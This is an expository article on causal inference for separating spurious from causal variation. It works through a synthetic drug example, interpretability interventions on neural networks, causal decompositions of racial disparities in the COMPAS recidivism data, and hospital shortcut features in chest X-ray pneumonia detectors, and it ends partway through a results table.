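# Causal inference for telling spurious from genuine variation in machine-learning systems

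## What makes variation spurious, and what a causal claim requires

Causal inference is the branch of statistics and computer science that studies which causal conclusions a body of data supports and what assumptions those conclusions require. Two quantities can vary together because one causes the other or because something else causes both, and the data may look identical in either case. This problem arises in machine learning both when a model is trained and when researchers try to explain how it works. Training strengthens whatever features predict the right answer in the training data, regardless of why they predict it. Researchers explaining a trained model often start from correlations too, between numbers inside the model and its output.

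### A drug that seems to save lives

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, work through an invented population of patients. A quarter of them have a natural resistance to a disease, which no one records. The rest follows from three rules:

- Resistant patients develop high blood pressure 95% of the time. Other patients never do.
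- Doctors give a certain drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of those without it.
- With the drug, resistant patients survive and the others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients survive, and 30% of the others.

In this population the drug lowers survival on average. If doctors gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they gave it to no one. The records suggest the opposite, since 74% of the patients who took the drug survive, against 32% of those who did not. This is because about 74% of the treated patients are resistant, compared with only about 5% of the untreated ones.

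The rules and their probabilities make up a structural causal model: a set of variables, each computed by an equation v = f(pa, u). Here pa stands for the variable's direct causes inside the model (its "parents"), and u for unobserved background factors, called exogenous variables. The model assigns probabilities to exogenous variables but does not explain what causes them. Resistance is an exogenous variable, and so is whatever makes a doctor depart from the usual practice in one case out of ten.

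Resistance is also a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together even if neither affects the other. It raises the chances of both getting the drug and surviving. Blood pressure is a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on its effect, because resistance influences prescribing only through blood pressure.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside. Formally, it replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. This cuts X off from its usual causes, so any remaining link between X and the outcome must come from X's effects. A randomised trial does this physically by assigning treatment with a coin flip instead of leaving the choice to the doctor. In this notation, the 74% is P(survival | drug) and the 25% is P(survival | do(drug)).

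Spurious variation is the part of an association between X and Y that does not come from X acting on Y. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, measure it by the difference P(y | x) − P(y | do(x)), which they call the experimental spurious effect. They mention the "obesity paradox" in intensive care, where patients with more body fat survive more often. The evidence suggests that the fat does not cause their higher survival, though the paradox has not been fully explained.

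### Three meanings of "spurious"

The link between drug and survival is a confounded association that would exist even if no one had built a predictive model. People who work on machine learning use "spurious" for two other things as well, and the hospital example can illustrate both.

Suppose the hospital trains a classifier to predict survival, with the drug entry in the patient's record as its only input. The most accurate rule is to predict survival for treated patients and death for untreated ones. It is right for 70% of patients, while always predicting death would be right for 56%. The same rule is right for 42.5% of patients at a hospital where a coin toss decides who gets the drug. Each hospital is an environment, meaning a setting with its own data distribution. The drug entry is a shortcut feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not where the data arise differently.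 The classifier's reliance on the drug entry is genuine, since changing the entry always flips the prediction. The problem is the relation between the feature and the label, which held only because of how the first hospital's doctors prescribed.

Next, suppose an analyst who does not know the classifier's inputs proposes that it predicts survival for patients with high blood pressure. Prescriptions track blood pressure in nine cases out of ten, so this explanation matches the classifier's output on 90% of patients. It is still false, because blood pressure is not an input, and changing it while leaving the drug entry alone would change no prediction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in research on the inner workings of AI systems, uses the term "interpretability illusions" for explanations that look valid without reflecting the computation.

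These are easy to confuse, and a remedy for one may not fix another. An explanation of the hospital's classifier can be correct even though the classifier relies on a shortcut, the drug entry. A classifier can also use a feature that does cause the outcome while its published explanation is wrong about which feature it uses. Finding out whether the drug works requires a trial on patients, or assumptions that can replace one. Exposing the shortcut requires data from another environment, or knowledge of how prescribing might change. Testing the analyst's explanation requires an experiment on the classifier.

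### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what observing one variable reveals about another, written P(y | x). Intervention concerns what happens to one variable when someone sets another, written P(y | do(x)). Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if something about it had been different.

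In the hospital example, a counterfactual question is what share of the patients who died untreated would have lived with the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues get 2.2%. The standard calculation has three steps. Abduction uses what happened to update the probabilities of the exogenous variables; here, patients who died untreated are very unlikely to be resistant. Action replaces the equation for the drug with the fixed value "given". Prediction runs the altered model with the updated probabilities. Patients who died untreated make up 48.3% of the population, and the resistant patients among them make up 1.05% of the population, which gives 0.0105 / 0.483. No trial could measure this share directly, because patients who have died untreated can't then be given the drug.

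The same levels apply to the inside of a neural network. A network computes its output in successive layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, imagine researchers who record the activations at layer 12 while a language model processes texts, then train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, to tell positive from negative sentiment. The probe reaches 92% accuracy on texts it was not trained on. This is evidence at the level of association. It supports the claim that a simple classifier can extract sentiment from layer 12, but it does not show that the network's output depends on that information.

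To reach the second level, the researchers would have to change the activations. They might shift layer 12's activations from the probe's "negative" side to its "positive" side on many reviews and count how often the network's classification changes. A large effect would show that this manipulation changes the output on these reviews, but not that layer 12 is the only layer that affects the output or that the effect carries over to other kinds of text.

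A question at the third level is whether one particular review that the network labelled negative would have been labelled positive if layer 12 had been different. An average does not answer this, because we can know that a manipulation flips the labels of six reviews in ten without knowing whether this review is one of the six.

Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. This figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors use loosely by convention, so it is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of wrong results.

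### Two models behind the same data

Why can't more data close the gap between levels? A stripped-down version of the sentiment case shows it. Let U be 1 when a review is positive and 0 when it is negative, with equal chances. Let S be 1 when layer 12 lies on the probe's positive side, and let Y be 1 when the network outputs "positive". Here are two candidate accounts of the network:

- Model A: S = U and Y = S. The output comes from layer 12.
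- Model B: S = U and Y = U. The output comes from an earlier layer, by a route that bypasses layer 12.

Under both models, S and Y agree on every review and half the reviews are positive, so collecting more reviews would not distinguish the models. But if we intervene to set S to 1, model A outputs "positive" every time, while model B does so half the time.

The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question asked, here P(Y = 1 | do(S = 1)). An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot separate. A and B belong to the same class as long as researchers only observe. An estimand is identifiable when every hypothesis in the class gives it the same value. This one is not identifiable, since A gives 1 and B gives 1/2. When judging identifiability, researchers usually ignore harmless relabelling, such as listing the same features in a different order. A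 single intervention would separate the two models. If researchers already know that no route bypasses layer 12, they can instead assume this to rule out B, and the existing observations are then enough.

The example illustrates a general limit. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove that without assumptions, observational data never determine the results of all interventions.

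The results of interventions don't always determine counterfactuals, as one of Ibeling and Icard's examples shows. One fair coin sets X, and a second stays hidden. In the first model, Y is 1 when X matches the hidden coin. In the second, Y copies the hidden coin. In both models, Y is 1 half the time whatever value anyone gives X, so no experiment can tell them apart. But changing X would change Y in every case in the first model and in no case in the second. Similarly, a drug that saves everyone who would have died and kills everyone who would have lived would produce the same death rate in a trial as a sugar pill, if the two groups are equal in size.

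Bareinboim and colleagues prove the general result, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. It states that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one level do not determine the answers to questions at higher levels. Ibeling and Icard add that no assumption strong enough to support arbitrary counterfactual conclusions can be verified statistically, even with unlimited experiments. Such assumptions have to come from another source, typically knowledge of how the system works.

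### A network as a causal model

For a hospital or an economy that knowledge is patchy. For a trained network it is, in one sense, complete. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing causal claims about networks, writes a small one out as three equations:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

X is the input, drawn from some collection of test cases, and it is the only exogenous variable. H₁ and H₂ are activations, and Y is the output. Fixing the input and the intervention determines every value. This is already a structural causal model, and its arrows don't need to be inferred from data because, as a heading in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) puts it, "the compute graph is the causal graph".

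A researcher can intervene just as directly, by overwriting H₂ with zeros, or with the value it took on a different input (activation patching), and letting the rest of the computation run. Either method replaces the function f₂ with a constant and removes the arrow into H₂, which is exactly do(H₂ = h). *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with weather, brains and economies, where no one can measure or set the smallest variables with perfect precision.

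Confounding can still occur inside a network. In the three equations above, H₁ affects the output only through the mediator H₂, but many real networks have connections that skip layers, so an early activation can affect both a later activation and the output, as in model B. A probe's accuracy is still ambiguous, but the experiment that resolves the ambiguity takes one more run of the network, whereas a hospital would need a trial.

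Researchers disagree somewhat about how far up the levels this reaches. Joshi and colleagues hold that activation patching normally gives evidence only about interventions, because a counterfactual also requires a structural model that says what stays fixed. That seems too strict for claims about a specific activation on a recorded input. The researcher already has the input, which is the exogenous variable, so there is nothing left to infer by abduction, and rerunning the network with the changed activation gives the answer. (If the network picks its words partly at random, the random draws are also exogenous and must be kept.) This fits a further result of Ibeling and Icard, that the interventional facts determine the counterfactual ones in a fully deterministic model. The objection still applies to claims about sentiment as such, because "had the network treated this review as positive"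 does not name an activation, and many changes to layer 12 may fit that description but give different outputs.

### What full access leaves open

A network's computation graph has no node labeled "sentiment", so someone has to propose sentiment as a variable and say which activations carry it. Geiger and colleagues observe that the low-level causal facts about a network, its weights and functions, account for everything it does but give people almost no understanding of why. Researchers therefore need to find higher-level variables that people can understand, and check that those variables accurately describe the computation. Without that check, the explanation may be a "just-so" story. The search is hard partly because a property like sentiment can be spread over many neurons, each of which also contributes to other properties, so there may be no single neuron that researchers can set to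 intervene on it.

An average effect also depends on the choice of inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines the causal model as the network together with a distribution of inputs, so an effect measured on film reviews is established only for film reviews. Even within a chosen distribution, estimates have sampling error, because no one can run every prompt. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this error for six small language models in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. They tested claims that a small set of attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) is enough to carry the answer to a task on more than a given share of prompts, and deliberately picked claims that were false by only half a percentage point. Estimates from 100 prompts supported these false claims 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts still did so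 16% of the time. Clearer claims take fewer prompts to settle, but a circuit's reported size can depend on exactly this kind of threshold.

More than one mechanism can produce good performance on the same task. He and colleagues examined ten training runs of one language model, Pythia-160m, that differ only in their random seed. All ten complete a certain kind of sentence with the right name 91 to 99% of the time. In two runs a single attention head is enough to carry the answer, in four it takes two heads, and in three it takes three. In the remaining run, the smallest sufficient set that the researchers found has five. Someone who explained one of these networks correctly and assumed that the explanation held for the others would usually be wrong. Even within one network, two pathways may each suffice for the same output, in which case explanations that name different parts can pass the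 same test.

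## The COMPAS data: splitting a racial disparity into causal and spurious parts

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. Courts in Broward County, Florida used it, and in 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica compared its scores with what the defendants did over the following two years. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants had a higher-risk score, against 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had a lower-risk score, against 28% of black defendants (as summarised in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025). ProPublica released its data, and researchers have since used it to test ideas about algorithmic fairness.

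These figures show a disparity but not how it arose. Race might affect the score directly, for example if the tool uses a stand-in for race. It might also affect the score through the criminal record, if police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct. Or the disparity might be spurious, if the groups differ in age, which predicts reoffending, but race itself has no effect on the score.

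The law treats these cases differently. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2022) relates them to two doctrines that US and EU courts apply. Disparate treatment means using a protected attribute such as race in the decision itself. Disparate impact means that a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group, and the law may still allow it if it serves a real business need. In one of the paper's examples, men were 14% more likely than women to be admitted to the University of California, Berkeley. A gap of that size could arise because admissions staff considered gender, which would be unlawful. It could also arise because men and women applied to different departments, some of which were harder to get into, and then the university might not have broken the law.

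### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

In 2018 Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim proposed a formula that divides such a gap into three parts. They summarise it in a follow-up paper that year (*Non-Parametric Path Analysis in Structural Causal Models*). Let X be race, with x₀ for the majority group and x₁ for the minority group. Let Y be the outcome, Z the confounders (here age and sex) and W the mediators (criminal record and current charge). The total variation, or parity gap, is P(y | x₁) − P(y | x₀).

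Write Y(x₀) for the outcome a person would have had with race set to x₀, and Y(x₀, W(x₁)) for the outcome with race set to x₀ but with the criminal record the person would have had under x₁. The three parts are then:

- Spurious: P(Y(x₀) = 1 | x₁) − P(Y = 1 | x₀). This compares minority defendants, with their race set to x₀, with actual majority defendants. Race has the same value on both sides, so any difference must come from something else, such as age.
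- Indirect: P(Y(x₀, W(x₁)) = 1 | x₁) − P(Y(x₀) = 1 | x₁). Only the criminal record changes.
- Direct: P(Y = 1 | x₁) − P(Y(x₀, W(x₁)) = 1 | x₁). The record stays put and race changes.

The parts add up to the total variation because each intermediate term is added once and subtracted once. If all the relationships are linear, each part is a product of the coefficients along the matching arrows, or a sum of such products. The same division applies to a language model's written reasoning, with the text as the mediator between question and answer.

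One objection is that nobody can set a person's race. Plecko and Bareinboim, in *COMPAS Analysis*, reply that they mean the signals of race, or its perception, rather than race itself. This works well for a single decision by someone who sees the signal, because an experimenter can change the name on a job application and leave the rest alone. The indirect effect is harder to interpret this way. Changing how a court perceives a defendant today would not alter past arrests, so we have to imagine police and courts perceiving the person differently over many years. That intervention is much vaguer, and different ways of specifying it could give different answers.

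The caveat above applies to the following results from *COMPAS Analysis*, which are in percentage points. The majority group is white defendants, and the minority group is all other defendants.

| Outcome | Majority | Minority | Direct | Through record and charge | Age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 39.4% | 48.0% | 1.5 ± 1.8 | 4 ± 0.8 | 3 ± 1.4 |
| Predicted to reoffend | 34.8% | 51.7% | 5.5 ± 1.75 | 7.5 ± 1.2 | 3 ± 1.5 |
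| Predicted to reoffend, among those who did not | 23.5% | 37.7% | 6.8 ± 2 | 5 ± 1.3 | 3 ± 2 |

The gap in predictions is about twice the gap in actual reoffending, but the age and sex part is the same size in both, so the extra disparity comes from the other two parts. Race has a statistically significant direct effect on the prediction but not on reoffending. Plecko and Bareinboim conclude that there is prima facie evidence of unlawful discrimination by Northpointe, which developed COMPAS.

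That conclusion seems too strong. "Direct" here means only that the effect does not pass through the mediators in the dataset: three counts of juvenile offences, the number of prior offences and the degree of the charge. If the tool also used employment history, which the dataset lacks, and employment history differed between the groups, its influence would appear in the "direct" column even if the tool never received any information about race. Still, if the diagram is right, the recorded variables can't account for the whole gap. The last row needs extra caution, because selecting people by an outcome that depends on age, record and possibly race can itself create associations among those variables.

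### Observing a value and setting it

The last column of the table combines age and sex. To separate them, Plecko and Bareinboim (2023) start from a different measure of spuriousness, the experimental spurious effect introduced earlier, P(y | x) − P(y | do(x)). It is defined for one value of X at a time. When it is zero for every x, observing X = x and setting X to x give the same probability of y, and researchers have long used this condition as a test for confounding. Plecko and Bareinboim also seek to explain the size of the difference.

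The total effect of changing X from x₀ to x₁ is P(y | do(x₁)) − P(y | do(x₀)). Plecko and Bareinboim prove the following identity:

total variation = total effect + (spurious effect at x₁ − spurious effect at x₀)

The identity follows from adding and subtracting the two interventional probabilities. With the survival rates from the hospital example, the total variation is 74 − 32 = 42 points and the total effect of the drug is 25 − 40 = −15 points. The spurious effect is 74 − 25 = 49 points for the drug and 32 − 40 = −8 points for no drug. The identity holds, since −15 + 49 − (−8) = 42.

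The total effect contains both the direct and the indirect effect, so analysts can divide it further with older methods. The 2023 paper adds a way to divide the spurious terms. Zhang and Bareinboim had already divided a spurious association among separate paths, but only for the covariance of X and Y.

### Holding back one background factor at a time

The method modifies the abduction step of the counterfactual calculation. In partial abduction, the analyst leaves some of the exogenous variables, say U₁, at their original probabilities and uses the evidence to update only the rest. The predicted probability of y is then

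Σ P(u₁) · P(y | x, u₁), summed over the values of U₁.

This differs from an intervention because the analyst does not replace any equation, but it can give the same answer. In the hospital, learning that a patient took the drug raises the probability that the patient is resistant from 25% to 74%. If we hold resistance back from this update, the probability stays at 25%. Only resistant patients survive on the drug, so the predicted survival rate is also 25%, the same as if we gave the drug to everyone. Spurious variation comes from comparing different kinds of people, so none remains once the treated patients have the same mix of resistance as the whole population.

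With several confounders, we can hold back their background factors one after another. Suppose first that the model is Markovian, meaning that no exogenous variable directly affects more than one observed variable. Let Z₁, …, Zₖ be the confounders, listed so that causes come before their effects, and let U₁, …, Uₖ be their exogenous variables. Write P₀ for P(y | x), P₁ for the same probability with U₁ held back, P₂ with U₁ and U₂ held back, and so on. Holding back all of them gives Pₖ = P(y | do(x)). Then

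P(y | x) − P(y | do(x)) = (P₀ − P₁) + (P₁ − P₂) + … + (Pₖ₋₁ − Pₖ).

This is a telescoping sum: the intermediate terms cancel. Each bracket is the share of the spurious effect that belongs to one background factor.

None of this would be much use if computing the shares required knowing the exogenous variables, which are unobserved by definition. But in a Markovian model it doesn't. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that

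Pᵢ = Σ P(y | z, x) · P(zᵢ₊₁, …, zₖ | z₁, …, zᵢ, x) · P(z₁, …, zᵢ),

where the sum runs over all values z of the confounders. Every term on the right involves only recorded variables. In words, the first i confounders keep the distribution they have in the whole population, and the remaining ones follow the distribution they have among people with X = x.

Their worked example has two confounders. B(p) stands for a variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0:

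- Z₁ ~ B(0.5)
- Z₂ ~ B(0.4 + 0.2·Z₁)
- X ~ B(0.3 + 0.2·Z₁ + 0.2·Z₂)
- Y = X + Z₁ + Z₂

The probability that X, Z₁ and Z₂ are all 1 is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21. The probability that X and only one of the confounders are 1 is 0.10 for each confounder, and the probability that only X is 1 is 0.09. These add up to 0.50. So among cases with X = 1, Z₁ and Z₂ are each 1 with probability 0.31 / 0.50 = 0.62, and the average of Y is 1 + 0.62 + 0.62 = 2.24.

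If we now hold back U₁, the probability that Z₁ is 1 returns to 0.5. The evidence that X = 1 still affects Z₂, which is 1 with probability 0.21 / 0.31 = 0.677 when Z₁ is 1 and 0.10 / 0.19 = 0.526 when Z₁ is 0. The average of these is 0.602, so the average of Y is 1 + 0.5 + 0.602 = 2.10.

If we hold back both factors, each confounder equals 1 half the time and the average of Y is 2.00, the same as under do(X = 1). The spurious effect of 0.24 therefore splits into about 0.138 for U₁ and 0.102 for U₂. U₁ gets the bigger share because it accounts for all of the 0.12 rise in Z₁ and, since Z₁ influences Z₂, for another 0.018 of the rise in Z₂. The paper gives 2.18 for the middle step and a split of 0.06 and 0.18, because it uses 0.21 / 0.31 for both values of Z₁.

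### Does the order matter?

It does, and sometimes a different order makes the shares impossible to compute. Suppose we hold back U₂ first. Recorded data give the probability that Z₂ is 1 for each value of Z₁, but they don't reveal how U₂ produces it. Here are two possibilities:

- In 40% of cases Z₂ is always 1, in 40% it is always 0, and in the remaining 20% it copies Z₁.
- In 60% of cases Z₂ copies Z₁, and in 40% it is the opposite of Z₁.

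Under both possibilities, Z₂ is 1 with probability 0.6 when Z₁ is 1 and 0.4 when Z₁ is 0, so the data would look identical. But holding back U₂ alone gives an average of 2.16 under the first possibility and 2.24 under the second. The share for U₂ would be 0.077 or zero, and we couldn't determine which from any amount of data. Plecko and Bareinboim make the same point with another pair of models that produce the same data but give 1 and 0.93 for a quantity of this kind.

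The causal order avoids the problem because a recorded variable can then replace the unrecorded one. U₁ fully determines Z₁ and affects everything else only through Z₁, so we can condition on Z₁ instead of U₁. U₂ determines Z₂ only when U₁ is also fixed, so no recorded variable can replace U₂ when only U₂ is fixed.

If neither confounder causes the other, both orders are valid and both sets of shares are identifiable, but they can disagree. If we change the example so that Z₂ is 1 half the time regardless of Z₁, the two confounders become interchangeable and the spurious effect is 0.20. Whichever confounder we hold back first contributes 0.096, and the other contributes 0.104. The disagreement is small here but could be larger where confounders interact strongly. So even correctly calculated shares are partly a matter of convention, although the total is the same in either order.

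### Hidden common causes

Many realistic models aren't Markovian, because a single unobserved factor may affect both X and a confounder. Plecko and Bareinboim handle this using treks, which are pairs of causal paths that start from the same exogenous variable, one leading to X and the other to Y. A trek is spurious if its path to Y does not go through X. Only the exogenous variables that start spurious treks create spurious variation, so the telescoping sum runs over them alone.

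Their example has five fair coins, U₁, U₂, U₁ₓ, U₂ₓ and Uₓ:

- Z₁ = U₁ and U₁ₓ
- Z₂ = U₂ or U₂ₓ
- X = Uₓ and (U₁ₓ or U₂ₓ)
- Y = X + Z₁ + Z₂

U₁ₓ is at the top of a spurious trek because it affects both X and Z₁. U₂ₓ is also at the top of one, but U₁ is not, because it has no effect on X. The average of Y given X = 1 is 13/6. It falls to 17/8 with U₁ₓ held back, and to 2 with both U₁ₓ and U₂ₓ held back. The spurious effect is therefore 13/6 − 2 = 1/6, with 1/24 from U₁ₓ and 1/8 from U₂ₓ.

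That calculation uses the coins themselves. The paper also gives a sufficient condition for computing the shares from recorded data. The anchor set of a group of exogenous variables consists of the observed variables, other than X, that the group affects directly. The condition is that the anchor set excludes Y and the group includes every spurious-trek top that influences a variable in the anchor set. U₁ₓ meets this condition because its anchor set contains only Z₁, which U₂ₓ does not influence.

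However, this example also shows why the condition is not sufficient. The paper's formulas for computing the shares from recorded data give 1/12 for each coin, which contradicts the direct calculation. The formulas fail because observing X = 1 creates a link between its causes. If X is 1 and U₁ₓ is 0, then U₂ₓ must be 1. So U₁ₓ carries information about Z₂ that Z₁ does not capture, and Z₁ can't be used in its place. One can also build a second model with the same diagram and the same data, in which Z₁ and Z₂ are themselves the shared factors. Holding back the factor behind Z₁ then gives 2.094 instead of 2.125 (17/8). The share is therefore not identifiable, because it differs between two models with the same diagram and data.

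The gap affects attempts to divide a spurious effect among confounders that share hidden causes with X, as with race in the COMPAS data. The total is unaffected, because with both factors held back the result equals P(y | do(x)), which in this diagram depends only on recorded variables. The shares are also unaffected in Markovian models, where the earlier proof holds.

### Age and sex in the COMPAS data

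For white defendants, Plecko and Bareinboim estimate an experimental spurious effect of −0.026 ± 0.004. Holding back sex first and then age, they attribute −0.004 ± 0.002 of this effect to sex and −0.022 ± 0.004, about 85%, to age.

The −0.026 most likely describes reoffending, not the COMPAS score. The version of the dataset shown in *Conditional Independence Tests*, an online companion to the authors' fairness work, has only one outcome column, which records whether the person reoffended within two years. The result is easy to misread as being about the score because the paper introduces Y while discussing the algorithm's predictions.

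On that reading, 39.4% of white defendants reoffended, and the model implies that about 42% would have if they had the same mix of ages and sexes as the whole dataset. White defendants in the data tend to be older. *COMPAS Dataset*, an online analysis of the same records, covers 2,454 white defendants and 4,760 others. Combined with the rank test in *Conditional Independence Tests*, these group sizes imply that a randomly chosen white defendant is older than a randomly chosen non-white one about 60% of the time, counting ties as half.

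The result also fits the earlier table. P(y | do(x₀)) is an average over everyone, and 66% of the people in the data are non-white, so the experimental spurious effect for white defendants should be −0.66 times the spurious effect in the 2018 formula. Dividing 0.026 by 0.66 gives 3.9 percentage points, within the margin of error of the 3 points that *COMPAS Analysis* reports for age and sex. The −0.026 should not be read as a share of the 8.6-point gap in reoffending, because the identity above also includes the spurious effect for non-white defendants, which the paper does not report.

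The estimate depends on the assumed causal diagram. *COMPAS Analysis* connects race to age and sex with a two-headed edge, which stands for an association that the model leaves unexplained. An arrow from age to race would make no sense, because growing older does not change anyone's race. The association might come from some historical process, or from selection, since the data include only people whom police arrested and COMPAS scored. If young black men are more likely to end up in the data than other young men, race and age will be associated there even if they are unrelated in the county's population.

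With two-headed edges, the problem from the previous section applies. The total of −0.026 only requires adjusting for age and sex together, but splitting it between them also requires assuming that recorded sex captures everything relevant about whatever links sex to race. The 2023 paper presents the COMPAS analysis as an application of its theorem for hidden common causes but uses its Markovian theorem for the split, which amounts to making this assumption. The assumption may well be harmless here, because the paper attributes so little of the total to sex.

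A more serious assumption is that race and reoffending have no hidden common causes except those that act through age and sex. If the neighbourhood where a person's family lived is associated with race and also affects reoffending, the method would count its influence as part of the effect of race, and the true spurious effect could be much larger than 2.6 points. The ± 0.004 doesn't cover this possibility, because it comes from resampling the same records and reflects only sampling error.

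*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica applied a two-year cutoff only to people who did not reoffend, so the dataset includes too many reoffenders. This excess would distort the decomposition to the extent that it varies with race or age.

The objection about intervening on race matters less for this estimate than for the direct and indirect effects. The 42% is the reoffending rate of white defendants after reweighting them to match the age and sex mix of all defendants. Demographers routinely make similar adjustments when they compare death rates between countries, without supposing that anyone could change a person's nationality. Someone who thinks do(race) is meaningless can still accept −0.026 as a description of how much the age and sex mix matters.

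### A different diagram and a range of answers

Rho and colleagues analysed the same data, but used an algorithm called Fast Causal Inference to help construct the causal diagram instead of drawing it all by hand. The algorithm finds which causal diagrams fit the statistical dependences in a dataset, while allowing for hidden common causes. They then used common sense to rule out some connections, such as an effect of the current charge on the number of prior offences. Where the algorithm left open the possibility of a hidden common cause, they allowed for one.

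The resulting diagram has no causal path from race to the COMPAS score, either direct or through the criminal record. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero by construction, and the entire gap is spurious. Black defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than others to score above 5 out of 10, and the estimated spurious effect is between 23.5 and 27.7 points.

By contrast, *COMPAS Analysis* attributes about 13 points of a 17-point gap to race acting directly or through the criminal record. The two studies group defendants differently (black and non-black in one, white and non-white in the other) and define a high-risk prediction differently, so the sizes of the gaps need not match. But the zeros in the other study come from its causal diagram, which, unlike the one in *COMPAS Analysis*, does not allow race to affect a person's criminal record, for example through biased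 policing. A reader who thinks that policing in Broward County treated black and white people differently has good reason to reject that diagram, and with it the conclusion that the gap is entirely spurious.

Rho and colleagues think that a spurious gap can still be unfair. They write that one might accept a non-causal path as not unfair if the outcome were actual reoffending. But the outcome here is a score produced by an algorithm, which could infer a defendant's zip code and use it in a way that disadvantages black defendants. The causal diagram would count this disadvantage as spurious because the zip code is not an effect of race.

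Their paper mainly deals with effects that the diagram and the data do not identify. It may still be possible to bound these effects, an approach called partial identification. Their method draws thousands of complete models that fit both the diagram and the data, computes the effect in each, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. A hidden variable could in principle take infinitely many values, but they prove that a finite number is enough to represent every possibility. For four yes-or-no variables that share hidden causes, that number is 2⁴ + 1 = 17. In a test on 50,000 simulated records, the ranges contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

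The bounds add little for race. If race has no effect on the score, intervening on race doesn't change the score, so the spurious effect equals the observed gap, which the data identify. The 4-point range mostly reflects sampling error. The results for sex and age better show what happens when the data don't identify an effect. The spurious effect of sex is between −12.8 and 15.2 points, so its direction is unknown. The direct effect of being over 30 is between −23.5 and 0.1 points. The paper's conclusion calls this effect negative, though the range just includes zero.

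*Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a randomised trial can only bound the share of patients whom a treatment harms through its side effects.

The 95% range in Rho and colleagues' method also differs from an ordinary confidence interval. More data would shrink the part that comes from sampling error, but not the part that comes from lack of identification. The models behind that second part all fit the data equally well, and which of them fall in the middle 95% depends on how the method weighted them at the start. A model outside the range may therefore fit the data as well as one inside it. When the worst case matters, Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest sampled values instead.

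## Chest X-rays and coloured digits: features that stop predicting in a new setting

The COMPAS analyses used one county's records, so they had to rely on an assumed causal diagram to separate causal from spurious variation. Data from several places provide another kind of evidence, because a feature that predicts well in one place may stop predicting in another. Chest X-rays are a well-documented example. Hospitals differ in which patients they X-ray and how they take the images.

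### A pneumonia detector that could tell hospitals apart

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They used X-rays from a third system, Indiana University's, only for testing. The share of images with a pneumonia label was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. Mount Sinai's share was high partly because most of its images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Its labelling software was also more liberal, counting an image as positive if the radiologist's report raised pneumonia as a possibility.

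The table gives each network's AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
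| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals looks much better than the others, with an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals. But within either hospital it does about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone. The improvement comes from ranking images from one hospital against images from the other. About 91% of the pneumonia images in the two collections are from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images are from NIH. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image has an AUC equal to the average of those two percentages, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried this on the test set.

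A separate network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%). One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. Cropping it out would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

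The problem also exists within a single hospital. Another network correctly separated all 6,254 test images from Mount Sinai into inpatient and emergency department scans. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could also use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked through the images by hand.

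### Changing how strongly hospital and disease are linked

These results show that the hospital can be identified from the image and would help with prediction, but not that the link between hospital and disease caused the pneumonia detector's behaviour. To test that, Zech and colleagues varied the link by assembling five sets of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals differed. This is an intervention on the training data that doesn't alter the images, and a network that relied only on signs of disease should have been largely unaffected by it.

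| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
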